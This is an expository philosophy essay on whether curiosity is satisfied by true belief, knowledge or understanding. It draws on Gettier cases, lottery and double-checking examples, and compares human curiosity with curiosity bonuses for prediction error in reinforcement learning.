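# What curiosity aims at: true belief, knowledge or understanding, compared with better prediction in a learning machine

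## What it means for curiosity to have an aim

Curiosity is a state that moves people and other animals to seek information, often information they have no practical use for. Psychologists study what triggers it and how it affects memory, while philosophers ask what it is a desire for. Machine learning researchers use the word for a technique that rewards a program for encountering things it cannot yet predict. Writers in all three fields say that curiosity aims at something, but they use "aim" in several different senses.

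Suppose a gardener, Marta, has grown a sunflower from a seed. (Whitcomb (2018), in *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, uses a plant growing from a seed as an example of something that naturally makes people curious.) The seed weighed a fraction of a gram. The plant, once cut and dried, weighs far more, yet the pot has lost almost no soil. Marta wonders where the extra material came from. It came mostly from the air. Leaves take in carbon dioxide and use water and the energy of sunlight to build it into sugars and fibre.

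Suppose she considers soil, water and air, guesses air for no reason, and believes it. Her belief is true, but if she had guessed soil, she would believe that with the same conviction. She will probably keep wondering if she notices how little she has to go on, though she won't if she is overconfident.

Suppose instead that she asks a competent botanist, who tells her, so that she now knows the answer. Philosophers disagree about what knowledge adds to true belief, but nearly all of them agree that it excludes being right by luck. Someone can have good reasons for a belief and still be right by luck. Imagine that Marta reads in an encyclopaedia with an excellent reputation that the material comes from the air. Unknown to her or anyone else, the editor had lost his notes on plants and filled in the entry with a guess. Marta has good reason to believe the entry, but her belief is true only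 because the editor guessed correctly. Cases like this, in which a belief is justified but true by luck, are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. Most philosophers deny that they are cases of knowledge. To Marta, though, getting the answer from the entry feels the same as getting it from the botanist.

Even the botanist's answer, "from the air", may leave her with little more than a fact she can repeat. She would understand how the plant grows if she grasped how the parts of the process depend on one another: what the leaf takes in, what the light does, and what the plant builds from the result. She could then work out things she couldn't from the answer alone, such as why the soil barely shrinks, or why a seedling in a dark cupboard grows tall and pale while its dry weight falls.

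Different philosophers have proposed true belief, knowledge and understanding as the aim of curiosity. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, lists belief, true belief, justified belief, knowledge and understanding as the natural candidates, and names Richard Foley and Alvin Goldman as defenders of true belief and Jonathan Kvanvig as a defender of understanding. Timothy Williamson calls curiosity a desire to know. According to Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, Foley, Goldman and Williamson made these claims in passing, without arguing for them.

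Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have their own reason to want arguments about what curiosity aims at. Many of them hold that truth is the goal of thinking. Whitcomb quotes a problem that Michael DePaul raised for this view. The beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory seem better to have than an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums, but truth alone cannot explain why. Several philosophers have suggested that some truths matter more because they satisfy curiosity, which is hard to assess without knowing what satisfying curiosity involves.

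### Four meanings of "aim"

Smith (2025) warns in *Curiosity and Mental Search* that talk of aims is slippery. She reports that Jane Friedman, who once described inquiry as directed at a goal, now doubts that it is coherent to say inquiry "aims at" anything. Specifying which of four things we mean by "aim" resolves much of this doubt.

The aim of curiosity may be its *satisfier*, the state that fulfils it. Whitcomb calls a state the "unique satisfier" of a desire when the desire becomes satisfied if and only if the person enters that state. Nourishment, for example, is the unique satisfier of hunger. Whitcomb thinks knowledge is the unique satisfier of curiosity, for reasons drawn from how people talk, how they inquire and how scientists work.

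People also use "aim" for *whatever makes the feeling stop*, which is easy to confuse with the satisfier because the two usually occur together. Kvanvig made the stopping point central. On his view, as Whitcomb reports it, the appetite behind inquiry is sated once the inquirer has a conviction of truth, whether or not that conviction amounts to knowledge. Whitcomb responds by imagining a pill that acts on a hungry person's nervous system to make her feel nourished. Her feeling of hunger goes away, but she hasn't been fed, so she only seems to have got what hunger is a desire for.

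The pill example shows that, for hunger at least, ending the feeling and satisfying the desire are different events. It does not show which state satisfies curiosity. If that state is knowledge, then Marta, with her botched encyclopaedia, is like someone who has taken the pill, because she feels settled but has missed what she was after. If it is true belief, she has what she was after, and only a convincing false answer would be like the pill. The example also does not show that curiosity resembles hunger. Curiosity might be more like the wish to be rid of an itch, which is fulfilled when the itching stops, whatever stopped it. At this stage Whitcomb says only that curiosity may be like hunger, which is enough to undercut Kvanvig's reasons for equating satisfaction with conviction. He argues for the likeness later.

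Curiosity can also persist when a person already has the knowledge. Smith borrows Friedman's case of a woman who has put her keys in her tennis bag and then spends twenty minutes wondering where they are. On the usual view of memory, she knows all along, because the answer is stored and will come back to her without any new information. Smith supports the case with an experiment in which Jordan Litman and colleagues asked participants twelve general-knowledge questions and had them rate how curious they were about each answer, then let them open sealed envelopes containing the answers. People reported the most curiosity, and opened the most envelopes, when they felt the answer was on the tip of their tongue. That feeling does not guarantee that the answer is in memory, but Smith cites evidence that it and related feelings of knowing are fairly reliable. She suggests that curiosity may aim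 at knowledge a person has consciously in mind, not just knowledge stored in memory.

Another sense of aim is *function*, what curiosity is for. In an animal, this is roughly the benefit that explains why evolution kept the trait, and in a machine it is the purpose for which engineers built the mechanism. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes a study that illustrates the biological benefit. Researchers put rats in an arena with a hidden escape route and chased them with a noisy remote-controlled car. Some of the rats had grown up in bare cages, others in cages with wooden toys, tunnels and metal enclosures to explore. The first time in the arena, only rats from the furnished cages escaped within the three minutes allowed. Their earlier exploring had won them no food but had taught them how to deal with objects.

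Curiosity can be satisfied without serving its function. One of Smith's characters looks up which films Daniel Craig starred in before he played James Bond. He gets what he wanted, but it doesn't improve his chances of survival. Nagel similarly distinguishes the immediate signals that drive a creature from the end they serve. She argues that in curiosity the signal is surprise and the end is gaining knowledge. On her account, creatures like us learn by correcting failed predictions, so an appetite for surprise tends to lead us to where there is something to learn.

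Finally, "aim" can mean a *goal that the curious creature represents* to itself, as Marta might think, "I want to know where this came from". Whether a creature has such a goal is a question about the contents of its mind, and neither the function of its curiosity nor the satisfier settles it. The draft paper *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* makes the point with hunger again. Hunger's function is to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal may want only to eat the thing in front of it and have no thought of nutrients at all. In the same way, the paper allows an "anodyne sense" in which curiosity aims at knowledge, since gaining knowledge is its function and brings it to an end, and denies that the animal must therefore represent knowing as its goal. (That one phrase covers function, satisfaction and stopping together, which does no harm in an argument about mental representation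 but would do a good deal in an argument about satisfiers.)

### Curiosity without the concept of knowledge

Small children and many animals seem curious, but it is doubtful that they have any concept of knowledge or truth. Kvanvig used this to argue against describing their inquiry, from their own point of view, as a search for knowledge or true propositions, because a creature cannot set itself a goal it cannot think about. Whitcomb accepts the premise. He first compares curiosity to thirst. Aristotle wanted H2O when he was thirsty, though he had never heard of hydrogen, because he could think of the same stuff as water. But this still requires some concept of the thing desired, and an infant may have no concept of the state that would satisfy its curiosity. Whitcomb therefore drops the assumption that a desire's content must include what satisfies it, and proposes that the content of curiosity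 is a question. An infant curious about what is in a box must be able to think about the box and about things being in it, but not about knowing. Knowledge of the answer can still be the only thing that satisfies its curiosity. Whitcomb finds support in how people speak, since they express a belief by asserting what they believe and express curiosity by asking what they are curious about.

Haziza objects to this solution, arguing that one can desire the answer to a question but hardly a question, and defends the older view that curiosity is a desire to come to know something for its own sake. The two philosophers disagree about what kind of attitude curiosity is, but both accept that knowledge, and only knowledge, satisfies it, which Haziza treats as a separate issue. We can therefore ask what satisfies a creature's curiosity without first deciding how much the creature can think about its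 own mind.

### The machine-learning vocabulary

The machines discussed here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action given what it has observed, and its *reward* is a number it receives as it acts. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely.

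Picture an agent that runs Marta's greenhouse. It has a camera and a set of scales, it can water pots and move them about, and its engineers reward it for the sunflowers it has at harvest. For months it receives nothing, so it has very little to tell it which of its actions helped. Engineers who face this problem can add a *curiosity bonus*, an additional reward for novelty, surprise or learning. (They can also train an agent on such a bonus alone.)

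Many versions of the bonus rely on a *world model*, the part of the agent that predicts what it will observe next, often given the action it is about to take. In the greenhouse, the world model might forecast tomorrow's reading on the scales if the agent moves a pot into the shade. The *prediction loss* measures how far such forecasts were from what happened, and training changes the world model to reduce it. One common bonus grows with the world model's current error, so the policy gets more reward for going where the forecasts are bad. The world model then learns from what the agent observes there, which reduces the same error that the policy is rewarded for finding. Nagel describes an interplay of this kind in animals and thinks that it speeds up their learning.

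Not all the senses of "aim" apply to such an agent. Its bonus has a designed function, which is to make the agent explore more widely and improve its world model's predictions. Its exploration can also die down, because once its forecasts for a corner of the greenhouse are good, it gets little bonus for exploring there. But the agent need not represent better prediction as a goal, since its training can use the bonus as just a number. A satisfier would require the agent to have a desire, which the set-up gives no reason to assume. The useful comparison is therefore uneven, since it sets the state that satisfies human curiosity against the result that engineers want from the machine's.

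Writers disagree about how close seeking knowledge is to seeking better prediction. Nagel draws on reinforcement learning in her account of animals and concludes that an appetite for surprise, in creatures that learn from it, amounts to a desire for knowledge. But the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* calls rewards for surprise or prediction error, as programmers commonly formulate them, inadequate to explain human curiosity.

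To judge between them, we have to ask which state satisfies curiosity and whether lowering prediction loss is a way of reaching it. The first answer determines what we need to check about the machine. If true belief is enough for Marta, it matters only whether a model with a lower loss is closer to the truth. If she needs knowledge, it also matters whether the model's successes are more than luck. If she needs understanding, good forecasts might fall well short, because an agent could learn to predict the sunflower's daily weight to the gram from the readings on its scales and still have nothing in it that corresponds to the air.

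## True belief or knowledge as what satisfies curiosity

Goldman and Foley held that true belief satisfies curiosity. Goldman calls curiosity "an interest in finding (and believing) truths", and Foley writes that nearly all of us are curious about the world and that "we intrinsically want to have true beliefs". On this view, Marta had what she wanted as soon as she guessed "air" and believed it, and the botanist had nothing to add. This may seem to make curiosity too easy to satisfy.

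According to Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Goldman thinks that true belief is the only thing worth having for its own sake from an intellectual point of view, and that justified and rational beliefs are good because they tend to be true. Philosophers call this position *veritism*. Goldman defends it partly by appealing to curiosity, pointing out that people want to find out what killed the dinosaurs even though the answer would make no material difference to them.

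Grimm doubts that curiosity is an appetite for truth in general. He imagines someone who sits down at a library desk and turns over a sheet of paper. If any truth would do, she could just as well count the specks of dust on the desk or join beliefs she already has into longer ones. Hardly anyone wants to do this, and Grimm thinks even an immortal with endless time would find it dreary. Something about the paper must have caught her interest. This is a good objection to a general appetite for truth, but it doesn't favour knowledge over true belief, because she could also know the number of specks. Both sides can agree that curiosity starts from a particular question. They disagree about whether a true belief about the answer is enough to satisfy it or knowledge is needed.

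Kvanvig holds that conviction is enough to satisfy curiosity, whether or not the belief is true. He says that inquirers see their goal as ascertaining whether something is so, while an outside observer would describe it as finding what they *perceive* to be true. He doubts that a mature science of inquiry would have any use for the concept of knowledge. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher of mind, similarly writes in a passage Haziza quotes that curiosity is satisfied once a creature "learns or otherwise comes to believe" an answer. Whitcomb replies to Kvanvig that some psychologists and anthropologists already study whether inquiry reaches the truth, so we can't assume that a mature science would ignore the difference between truth and conviction. His hunger pill example also showed that a feeling can end without a desire being satisfied.

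Kvanvig is probably right about when people stop inquiring. If Marta becomes convinced that the plant's material came from the soil, she will drop the question. But if a friend corrects her a year later, she will say that she had not found out before where the material came from. She therefore seems to have wanted more than conviction, unless curiosity really is like an itch.

### Four arguments from speech and practice

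Whitcomb argues that knowledge is what satisfies curiosity because, he claims, this view best explains why certain things seem wrong or right. His first example is the sentence "I know that p, but I'm curious: is p the case?", which sounds defective whatever statement replaces p. He thinks this is because the speaker claims to have both a desire and the thing that satisfies it, like someone who is hungry after being nourished.

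The sentence supports the claim that knowledge is *enough* to satisfy curiosity, but it does little to show that anything less would fail. Everyone who knows something believes it truly, so if true belief satisfies curiosity, knowledge does too, and the sentence should sound just as bad. Whitcomb concedes that his rivals can say this. A better test would describe someone who has the true belief without the knowledge: "She's right that it came from the air, but she was only guessing, and she's still curious." That sounds fine, which is a problem for the true-belief view, though its defender can answer that people who are only guessing don't really believe what they guess.

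Whitcomb's next example is his own habit of sometimes checking his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, although he knows well before the fifth check that it is working. He thinks this goes wrong in the same way as eating after one is full. He takes the checking to come from curiosity rather than a desire for reassurance or certainty, because it comes with a feeling of wonder. He adds that if you asked him whether he knew the alarm was set, he would sheepishly admit to being neurotic and wouldn't say that he wanted certainty.

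He makes the opposite mistake about a grocery store. Late at night he tends to believe it is open without checking a schedule. Sometimes he is right, but he never knows whether it is open. Whitcomb says he stops inquiring too early, like someone who leaves the table before being nourished. This case is harder for the true-belief view to explain, because when the store is open he has a true belief, yet something still seems wrong.

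The obvious reply is that the problem has nothing to do with curiosity. People ought to have reasons for what they believe, and he has none. A thief who eats a stolen dinner is no longer hungry, even though he shouldn't have stolen it. In the same way, a lucky belief about the store might satisfy curiosity while breaking a separate rule against unjustified belief. The rule also covers the alarm clock, since by the fifth check he is failing to settle on something he has every reason to believe. Whitcomb describes this rival view himself and says that there is "much to be said" in comparing it with his own, but he doesn't claim that the examples so far refute it.

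His fourth argument is that researchers sometimes say they believe a hypothesis but don't know it, so more research is needed. If we take them at their word, inquiry properly ends in knowledge. Some philosophers of science would reinterpret the remark, because they think science needs only justification and truth. They can point out that no sensible scientist would reopen a finished inquiry on being told that her belief was justified and true but fell short of knowledge. For example, she wouldn't repeat an experiment just because the correct data report she had read happened to lie in a stack of mistaken ones.

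Whitcomb answers that learning such a thing about your belief gives you evidence that it is *true*, and nobody loses knowledge by getting evidence for what they know. This is right. Moreover, if a reliable informant tells the scientist that her belief is true but only by luck, she can now know it on the informant's word, even if she didn't before. Every view therefore predicts that she will leave the inquiry closed, so her behaviour supports none of them.

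Whitcomb also points to replication. Scientists ask for the same result from different people in different places, and they give most weight to a theory when several kinds of evidence support it. These habits tend to remove the luck that keeps a justified true belief from being knowledge. He illustrates this with tourists driving through an area full of fake barns, which are facades that look real from the road. A tourist who happens to look at the one real barn has a justified true belief that it is a barn, but only by luck. If she examined several barns independently, she would discover the facades, give up her belief, and eventually regain it on better grounds. Whitcomb asks why scientists would work like this if true belief were enough for them, and he sees no obvious answer. One answer is that scientists can't directly check which of their beliefs are true, so even if they wanted only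 the truth, they would use methods that don't depend on luck, because those are the methods that find it.

### The lottery ticket and the botched encyclopaedia

Whitcomb thinks that lotteries break the tie. Suppose you hold one ticket among an enormous number, you are curious whether it will lose, and it will in fact lose. You could conclude that it will lose because the odds against it are overwhelming. Your belief would be true, and your evidence for it as strong as anyone's evidence for a scientific theory. It would still be improper, he says, to replace your curiosity with this belief. You may put the question aside without investigating further, as long as you don't close it by believing an answer. Your belief would be justified but wouldn't be knowledge, so a rule that requires only justification can't explain why it would be improper to settle for it.

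Whitcomb is more lenient about Gettier cases. Marta doesn't know the answer when she gets it from the botched encyclopaedia, so by his account it is improper for her to close the question. He admits that this is hard to accept, but compares her to a driver who misreads a speed limit. If an optical illusion makes a 45 sign look like a 55 sign and you drive at 55, you are going too fast, but you have an excuse. More generally, if an action is proper only when some condition holds, a person who is justified in thinking that it holds has an excuse for acting. Marta is justified in thinking that she knows, so she has an excuse. The ticket holder has none, because anyone can tell on reflection that the odds alone don't give her knowledge. Whitcomb thinks his view gains support from explaining why the two cases strike us differently.

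The view that curiosity is satisfied by a *justified belief that one knows* can explain the difference equally well, since Marta has such a belief and the ticket holder can't. Whitcomb rejects this view because it is more complicated, and because it implies that only a creature with the concept of knowledge could satisfy its curiosity. The second reason is stronger, because an infant that looks inside a box surely satisfies its curiosity, even if it lacks that concept.

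All of this is about when it is proper to stop inquiring. To draw a conclusion about what satisfies curiosity, Whitcomb relies on the claim that inquiry properly ends when the desire driving it is satisfied. An example from Haziza's *Inquiring and Making Sure* raises a problem for that claim, though he uses it for another purpose. Carlos is on his way home to cook and can't remember whether he has any tomatoes, so he stops to buy some. He already has plenty in his kitchen, so his desire to have enough tomatoes is satisfied, but he is still right to go to the shop. A person can have what he wants and still have good reason to keep trying to get it, because he can't tell that he has it.

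A veritist can say the same about the lottery. The ticket holder's belief that her ticket will lose is true, but nothing entitles her to treat the matter as closed. She is like a Carlos who drives past the shop on a hunch that he has tomatoes and turns out to be right. Whitcomb could reply that he means "proper" in a stricter sense, in which Carlos's trip was pointless and merely excusable. But then we need a way to tell whether we disapprove of the ticket holder because she does something improper in this strict sense or only because she is reckless, and the example doesn't provide one.

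Haziza considers a remark that avoids the problem, because it is about curiosity and not about when to stop. Someone says he believes his ticket didn't win, but he doesn't know whether it did, so he is still curious. This makes sense. If his belief is also justified and true, as we may suppose, then a justified true belief has not satisfied his curiosity.

A lottery case suggests that the speaker's trouble isn't just a lack of confidence, although "I believe" often signals hesitation and a hesitant speaker might not have the kind of belief that Goldman and Foley had in mind. Suppose the draw has taken place, and one of ten million tickets has won. If he relies on the odds alone, the chance that he is wrong is one in ten million. Newspapers surely misprint numbers more often than that. Yet he stays curious when he has only the odds, and stops when he reads the winning number in the newspaper,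 although his evidence may then be slightly more likely to mislead him. The belief he gets from the newspaper depends on how the draw went, whereas he could have worked out the odds before the draw. He seems to want some connection of this kind between his belief and the facts. Most philosophers think knowledge requires such a connection, and a belief can be confident and true without it.

The Gettier case is much less persuasive. Marta feels settled after reading the entry. If she learned the whole story, including that the editor's guess was correct, she would then know the answer. If she learned only that the editor had guessed, her curiosity would revive, but she would also have lost her reason for the belief and perhaps the belief itself. The true-belief view therefore predicts how her curiosity behaves at every point. The knowledge view implies that she missed what she was after, but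 people who don't already hold that view may not find this obvious.

### Haziza's definition and the phrase "curious to know"

Haziza uses three examples to refine the view that curiosity is a desire to know. If he needs his medication and wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open, it would be odd to call him curious, since he wants the information only to get the medicine. Curiosity must therefore be an *intrinsic* desire, a desire to know for its own sake. It must also be a desire to *come to* know, because people can want to keep knowledge they already have without being curious about it. Finally, a person who hears that anyone who knows what is in a box will die at once can still be very curious about its contents, even if she sincerely says she doesn't want to know. Haziza compares her to someone who would love more chocolate but cares more about the calories. She still wants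 to know what is in the box but has decided not to find out. He concludes that a person is curious about a question if and only if she has a *some-things-considered* intrinsic desire to come to know the answer. "Some-things-considered" means that other desires may outweigh it.

His evidence that the desired state is knowledge comes from "curious to" followed by a verb, a construction that earlier writers on curiosity had ignored. He argues that being curious to do something is wanting to do it in order to come to know something. "I'm curious to meet the new neighbour" sounds natural, but "I'm curious to ask Ann for a lift home" sounds strange unless the speaker wants to see how Ann reacts. In another example, Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting, sees it, and wants to see it again a few days later because she enjoyed it. She is no longer curious to see it because she now knows what it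 looks like.

Haziza infers from how we use the word "curious" that being curious about a question is the same as being curious to know the answer. A speaker can sensibly say that he is curious what Ann is doing but not curious to *see* what she is doing. The sentence no longer makes sense if "see" is replaced with "know". Haziza adds that we can want to be sure of an answer, or want to guess it, but can't be "curious to be sure" or "curious to guess".

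These last two examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can be sure of something false and can guess wrongly, so a veritist would also expect both phrases to sound bad. A better test is a phrase for getting the right answer without knowing it, such as "I'm curious to guess correctly who won". That sounds bad too, so Haziza's argument still holds, but it isn't strong evidence, because many verbs sound odd after "curious to".

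A veritist might also question how much "know" means in ordinary speech. Goldman, in the passage about dinosaurs that Grimm quotes, moves from curiosity to saying that we "seek knowledge" for practical reasons as well. If people often use "know" just to mean having the right answer, then "curious to know" shows only that curiosity is about getting answers right, which nobody in this debate except perhaps Kvanvig and Carruthers would deny. But the lottery player believes the right answer for good reasons and still says that he does not know it, so he, at least, uses "know" to mean more than having a true belief.

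### Kelp's objections to veritism, and Hu's defence

The philosopher Christoph Kelp argues that the goal of inquiry is knowledge, because an inquirer can have a justified true belief and still have work to do. He rejects veritism, the view that the goal is true belief, and his argument is about all inquiry, whether or not curiosity motivates it. Hu (2023) replies to him in *A defense of the veritist account of the goal of inquiry*.

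In one case, a buyer hires a geologist for two weeks to find out whether a mine still has diamonds in it. After a day, her team brings her some stones that pass every available test, so she concludes that the mine still has diamonds and flies home. The stones are fakes that the seller planted, but there are real diamonds in a hidden corner of the mine. The geologist therefore has a justified true belief. Yet the buyer, who has heard about the fakes, can rightly insist that she go back to work. Kelp holds that someone who has achieved the aim of an activity has no remaining commitment to pursue it. So the aim of her inquiry must be something she still lacks, and he proposes that it is knowledge.

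Hu changes the story so that the stones are real and the news is false. The seller has discovered that the mine is richer than he thought and has made up the story about fakes to scare off buyers. The geologist now knows that there are diamonds, but the buyer, having heard the news, can still send her back to test stones from other parts of the mine. By Kelp's reasoning, knowledge wouldn't be the aim of her inquiry either. Hu explains that she owes the buyer evidence that would convince him, and her report no longer would. Hu thinks she owes him this even before she hears the news herself, because she is working for him. A defender of Kelp might say instead that she has to return only once she hears the news, which destroys her knowledge. Hu's view seems right, so what a contract requires is a poor guide to what an inquiry aims at.

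In Kelp's other case, a prison warder has to find out whether any inmate has illegal drugs. He finds white powder under an inmate's bed, the inmate confesses, and the warder concludes that someone has drugs. He then discovers that the powder isn't a drug and the confession was false. His conclusion was still true, because a different inmate had drugs all along. The warder's discovery seems to be progress. Kelp reasons that if the warder was still making progress, he hadn't yet reached his goal, even though he already had a justified true belief.

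Hu replies first that the knowledge view can't explain the progress. Before the discovery the warder had a justified true belief, and afterwards he has no reason to think anyone has drugs, so he seems no closer to knowing. Kelp has a fair answer. Progress towards knowledge can involve giving up a belief that was never going to become knowledge on its present grounds, just as a driver fifty metres from her destination, but across a river from it, makes progress by driving away towards the bridge.

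The more interesting part of Hu's reply is a richer form of veritism. He says that someone who asks whether any inmate has drugs is usually also asking what evidence there is and whether it is good enough. The warder at first answered the main question correctly but the question about the evidence wrongly. He has now corrected the second answer, and the veritist can count that as progress towards truth. To the objection that we ask about evidence only as a means to answering the main question, Hu replies that true beliefs about the evidence are worth having in themselves, and that when we can't settle one question without the other, we should judge the inquiry into both as a whole. He can then explain why a person who arrives at a truth by wishful thinking has partly failed, since she has a false belief about how good her grounds are.

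The same move works for two of the earlier examples. Marta believes, falsely, that the encyclopaedia entry rests on research. Whitcomb's grocery belief presumably comes with an assumption that he has some reason for it. But the richer view comes very close to the knowledge view. Once the aim of inquiry includes being right about the grounds of one's belief, it excludes most of the luck that knowledge excludes. (Some philosophers responded to Gettier by defining knowledge as justified true belief that doesn't rest on anything false.)

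The lottery case again distinguishes the two views. The ticket holder correctly believes that her ticket lost, that her only evidence is the odds, and that the odds make a loss overwhelmingly likely. She needn't have any false belief about her evidence, yet she still wants to find out. Hu could say that she is wrong to think the odds "good enough", but they are good enough to make her belief very probably true. If he means good enough for her to *know*, his account relies on knowledge after all.

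Kelp's cases are at best indirect evidence about what satisfies a curious person, because the geologist is working for a fee and the warder is following orders. Neither has to be curious, and by Haziza's definition they aren't if they want the answer only for the sake of their jobs. Hu's replies weaken this evidence further.

### Curiosity about what one already knows

If knowledge satisfies curiosity, it is puzzling that people so often go back to check what they know. Friedman's *Checking Again* (2019) sets aside habitual gestures like jiggling a lock a few extra times, but treats typical double-checkers as genuine inquirers trying to get more information. Friedman has also defended a rule that makes double-checking look like a mistake. Archer's *Wondering about What You Know* states this rule, the *ignorance norm*, as saying that a person who knows the answer to a question ought not, at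 the same time, to wonder or inquire about it. Archer argues against the norm and holds that wondering and inquiring have other functions besides moving someone from ignorance to knowledge.

Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues against the norm with everyday examples. Deming knows that she locked her front door but goes back to try the handle. Riley solves an equation in an exam, gets x = 15, and substitutes 15 into the original equation to confirm it. Carla's research team knows from light microscopy that certain blood cells contain dense bodies, and looks for them again with an electron microscope, which relies on a different physical process. None of them seems to be doing anything wrong. In Woodard's view, they can know and still want certainty, a belief that will stand up better to new evidence, protection against a kind of error that the first method couldn't rule out, or the knowledge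 *that* they know.

One could resist by saying that people stop knowing while they check. *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* discusses Guido Melchior's claim that when we try to check something, we tend to think we don't know it. That may well be so, but it doesn't follow that we don't know it. Woodard compares two students who both know the answers to an exam. Alysha prepared well, finishes early and spends the last ten minutes checking her work. Brad prepared less and runs out of time. It would be strange if Alysha lost her knowledge while she checked and Brad kept his.

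Another reply is that the checker has a further question. Deming might be asking whether she knows that the door is locked, because she doesn't yet know that she knows it. Woodard answers that this confuses Deming's reason for checking with what she is checking. She may be checking because she wants to know that she knows, but she is investigating the door. It is also hard to think of any question Riley could be asking other than whether x is 15. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, suggests instead that an inquirer may deliberately set aside something she knows, depending on what she wants from the inquiry. Riley would then be treating the answer as open for the check, much as an auditor adds up figures she has no reason to doubt.

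Haziza accepts that it can be rational to double-check what one knows, but argues that the checker is still aiming at knowledge. In one example, a surgeon named Evelyn has studied her patient's file all morning and knows that she has to remove the left kidney, yet she looks at the file once more just before the operation. Arianna Falbo uses this case against the knowledge view, arguing that if inquiry aimed at knowledge, Evelyn would be trying to reach a goal she had already reached. Haziza replies that people sensibly pursue goals they have already reached all the time. Carlos bought tomatoes that he already had, and a driver who isn't sure that she locked her car presses the button on her key again. The driver wants to make sure that the car is locked because she wants it to be locked. In the same way, Evelyn is making sure that she knows which kidney to remove, which she wouldn't care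 about doing if she didn't care about knowing.

This reply works, but anyone who uses it to defend the knowledge view must give up the principle that there is something wrong with pursuing a goal one has already reached. Whitcomb relied on that principle when he compared checking the alarm clock to eating on a full stomach. He can probably do without it, because Woodard agrees that repeated checking becomes irrational at some point, and checking five times before bed may well be past that point.

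Double-checking is a weaker objection to the knowledge view of curiosity than to the knowledge view of inquiry, because most double-checkers aren't curious. Evelyn checks for the sake of her patient, Deming wants her door to be locked, and Riley presumably wants the marks. None of this is curiosity on Haziza's definition, for the same reason that he isn't curious whether the pharmacy is open. Woodard's own linguistic evidence supports this. It sounds fine to say "I know that I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking", especially if one adds a reason, but it sounds wrong to say "I know that I bought the tickets, but I *wonder* whether I did". She takes the contrast to suggest that people can inquire without wondering. That would refute the claim that inquiry has to stop at knowledge, but wondering might still have to stop there.

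Carla's case is harder to dismiss. We can imagine that she has no practical purpose and repeats the observation purely out of interest in whether the dense bodies are there, although she already knows that they are. If that is possible, then either her curiosity aims at something stronger than knowledge, such as certainty, or it has continued after being satisfied. The second possibility isn't absurd. Deigan, in *Wondering as Appetitive Desire*, argues that wondering about something is having a kind of appetite for knowing it or finding it out, and that wondering may not be subject to rational norms at all. People who have eaten enough sometimes still want to eat, and we don't conclude from this that their hunger was for something more than food.

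Curiosity doesn't usually require certainty. Most people who ask a botanist where a sunflower gets its material will believe the answer and go on to wonder about something else. Marta can't rule out every way the botanist might be mistaken, so in that sense she isn't certain of what he told her, and by that standard she would be certain of very little else. If only certainty would do, hardly anyone's curiosity would ever be satisfied.

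## Understanding as what satisfies curiosity

A correct answer can leave someone as puzzled as before. Marta believes the botanist's answer, "from the air", but she may have no idea how a gas could turn into a stalk. Some philosophers conclude that curiosity like hers aims at understanding, which takes more than knowing the answer.

### What understanding adds to a list of facts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates three uses of the word "understanding". In the first, as when John understands that he has to meet Harold at two o'clock, understanding is little more than knowing. *Understanding-why* is grasping why something is so, such as why a house burned down. *Objectual understanding* covers a whole subject, such as politics or the growth of plants. Grimm compares such a subject to a system whose parts depend on one another.

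Marta could understand why the soil in her pot barely shrank and still understand very little about plants in general. This difference matters for the work of Duncan Pritchard, who has written more than anyone else discussed here on understanding as a goal of inquiry. Carter and Gordon explain in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* that he first claimed a special value for understanding why something is so (understanding-why). His later work is about the much larger goal of understanding reality as a whole.

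Both kinds require more than a stock of facts. A student can memorise a textbook, know every sentence in it, and understand almost none of it. Philosophers say she hasn't *grasped* how the facts fit together, but "grasp" is a metaphor and they disagree about what it stands for. Some think it is an ability: a person who grasps how plants grow can work out answers that nobody has given her. Pritchard thinks such a person has simply acquired more truths, including truths about how the others are related. Pritchard (2021) reports in *Veritic Desire* that Grimm thinks grasping is a special kind of knowledge of causes that doesn't consist in believing propositions.

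### The house fire and the tides

Suppose faulty wiring has burned down a family's house. An investigator tells the mother, and she tells her young son when he asks why it happened. He trusts her, and her source is good, so he now knows that the wiring caused the fire. But he has no idea how wires could start a fire, so he couldn't say whether turning off the electricity would have prevented it, or whether the wiring at his school might be dangerous too. His mother understood as soon as the investigator told her the same thing, because she already knew that a damaged wire can overheat and set fire to whatever is near it. Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, made a case of this kind well known.

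The boy must have some idea of what wires are, or he would only be repeating a phrase. So the case requires him to know enough to believe the explanation but too little to see how it works. The explanation must also be true. If he thought an arsonist had burned the house down, he wouldn't understand why it burned, no matter how well he could describe what arsonists do.

Pritchard (2016), in *Seeing It for Oneself*, applies the point to curiosity. A woman wonders why there are tides. An expert tells her that the moon's gravity causes them, and she believes him. She has a rough idea of gravity as what keeps her feet on the ground, but she can't see how it could make the moon move the sea. Pritchard says that she knows why there are tides, but that her curiosity is "manifestly" not satisfied. We would expect her to keep questioning the expert. It doesn't help to require, as the philosopher Alan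 Millar does, that an inquirer also know *how* she knows the answer, because this woman knows she got it from an expert and is still baffled.

Pritchard adds that she *ought* not to be satisfied, since a person who was generally content with such answers would lack intellectual virtue. This is probably true, but it is weaker evidence about what satisfies curiosity. If the woman had shrugged and changed the subject, we might think her dull, but it wouldn't follow that she had failed to get what she wanted.

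### One question or two

A defender of the knowledge view can say that the woman has found out what causes the tides and now has a new question, which is how the moon's pull moves the water. Similarly, if someone learns who committed a murder and immediately wonders about the motive, we wouldn't say that she is still curious about who did it. Whitcomb holds that being curious about a whole subject consists in having questions about it, so he can treat curiosity about the tides as a series of questions, each of which knowledge would settle. Pritchard's own description of the case supports this reply, because he expects the woman to move from knowledge to understanding by asking the expert more questions.

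But she could receive the next answer in the same way as the first. The expert might tell her that the moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and that this difference stretches the oceans into two bulges. She could believe and repeat this and still be as baffled as before. Mathematics students often check each line of a proof and know that it follows from the lines before, but still don't see why the theorem is true. Someone can sensibly complain, "I have all the facts, but I still don't get it," and another fact of the same sort may not help.

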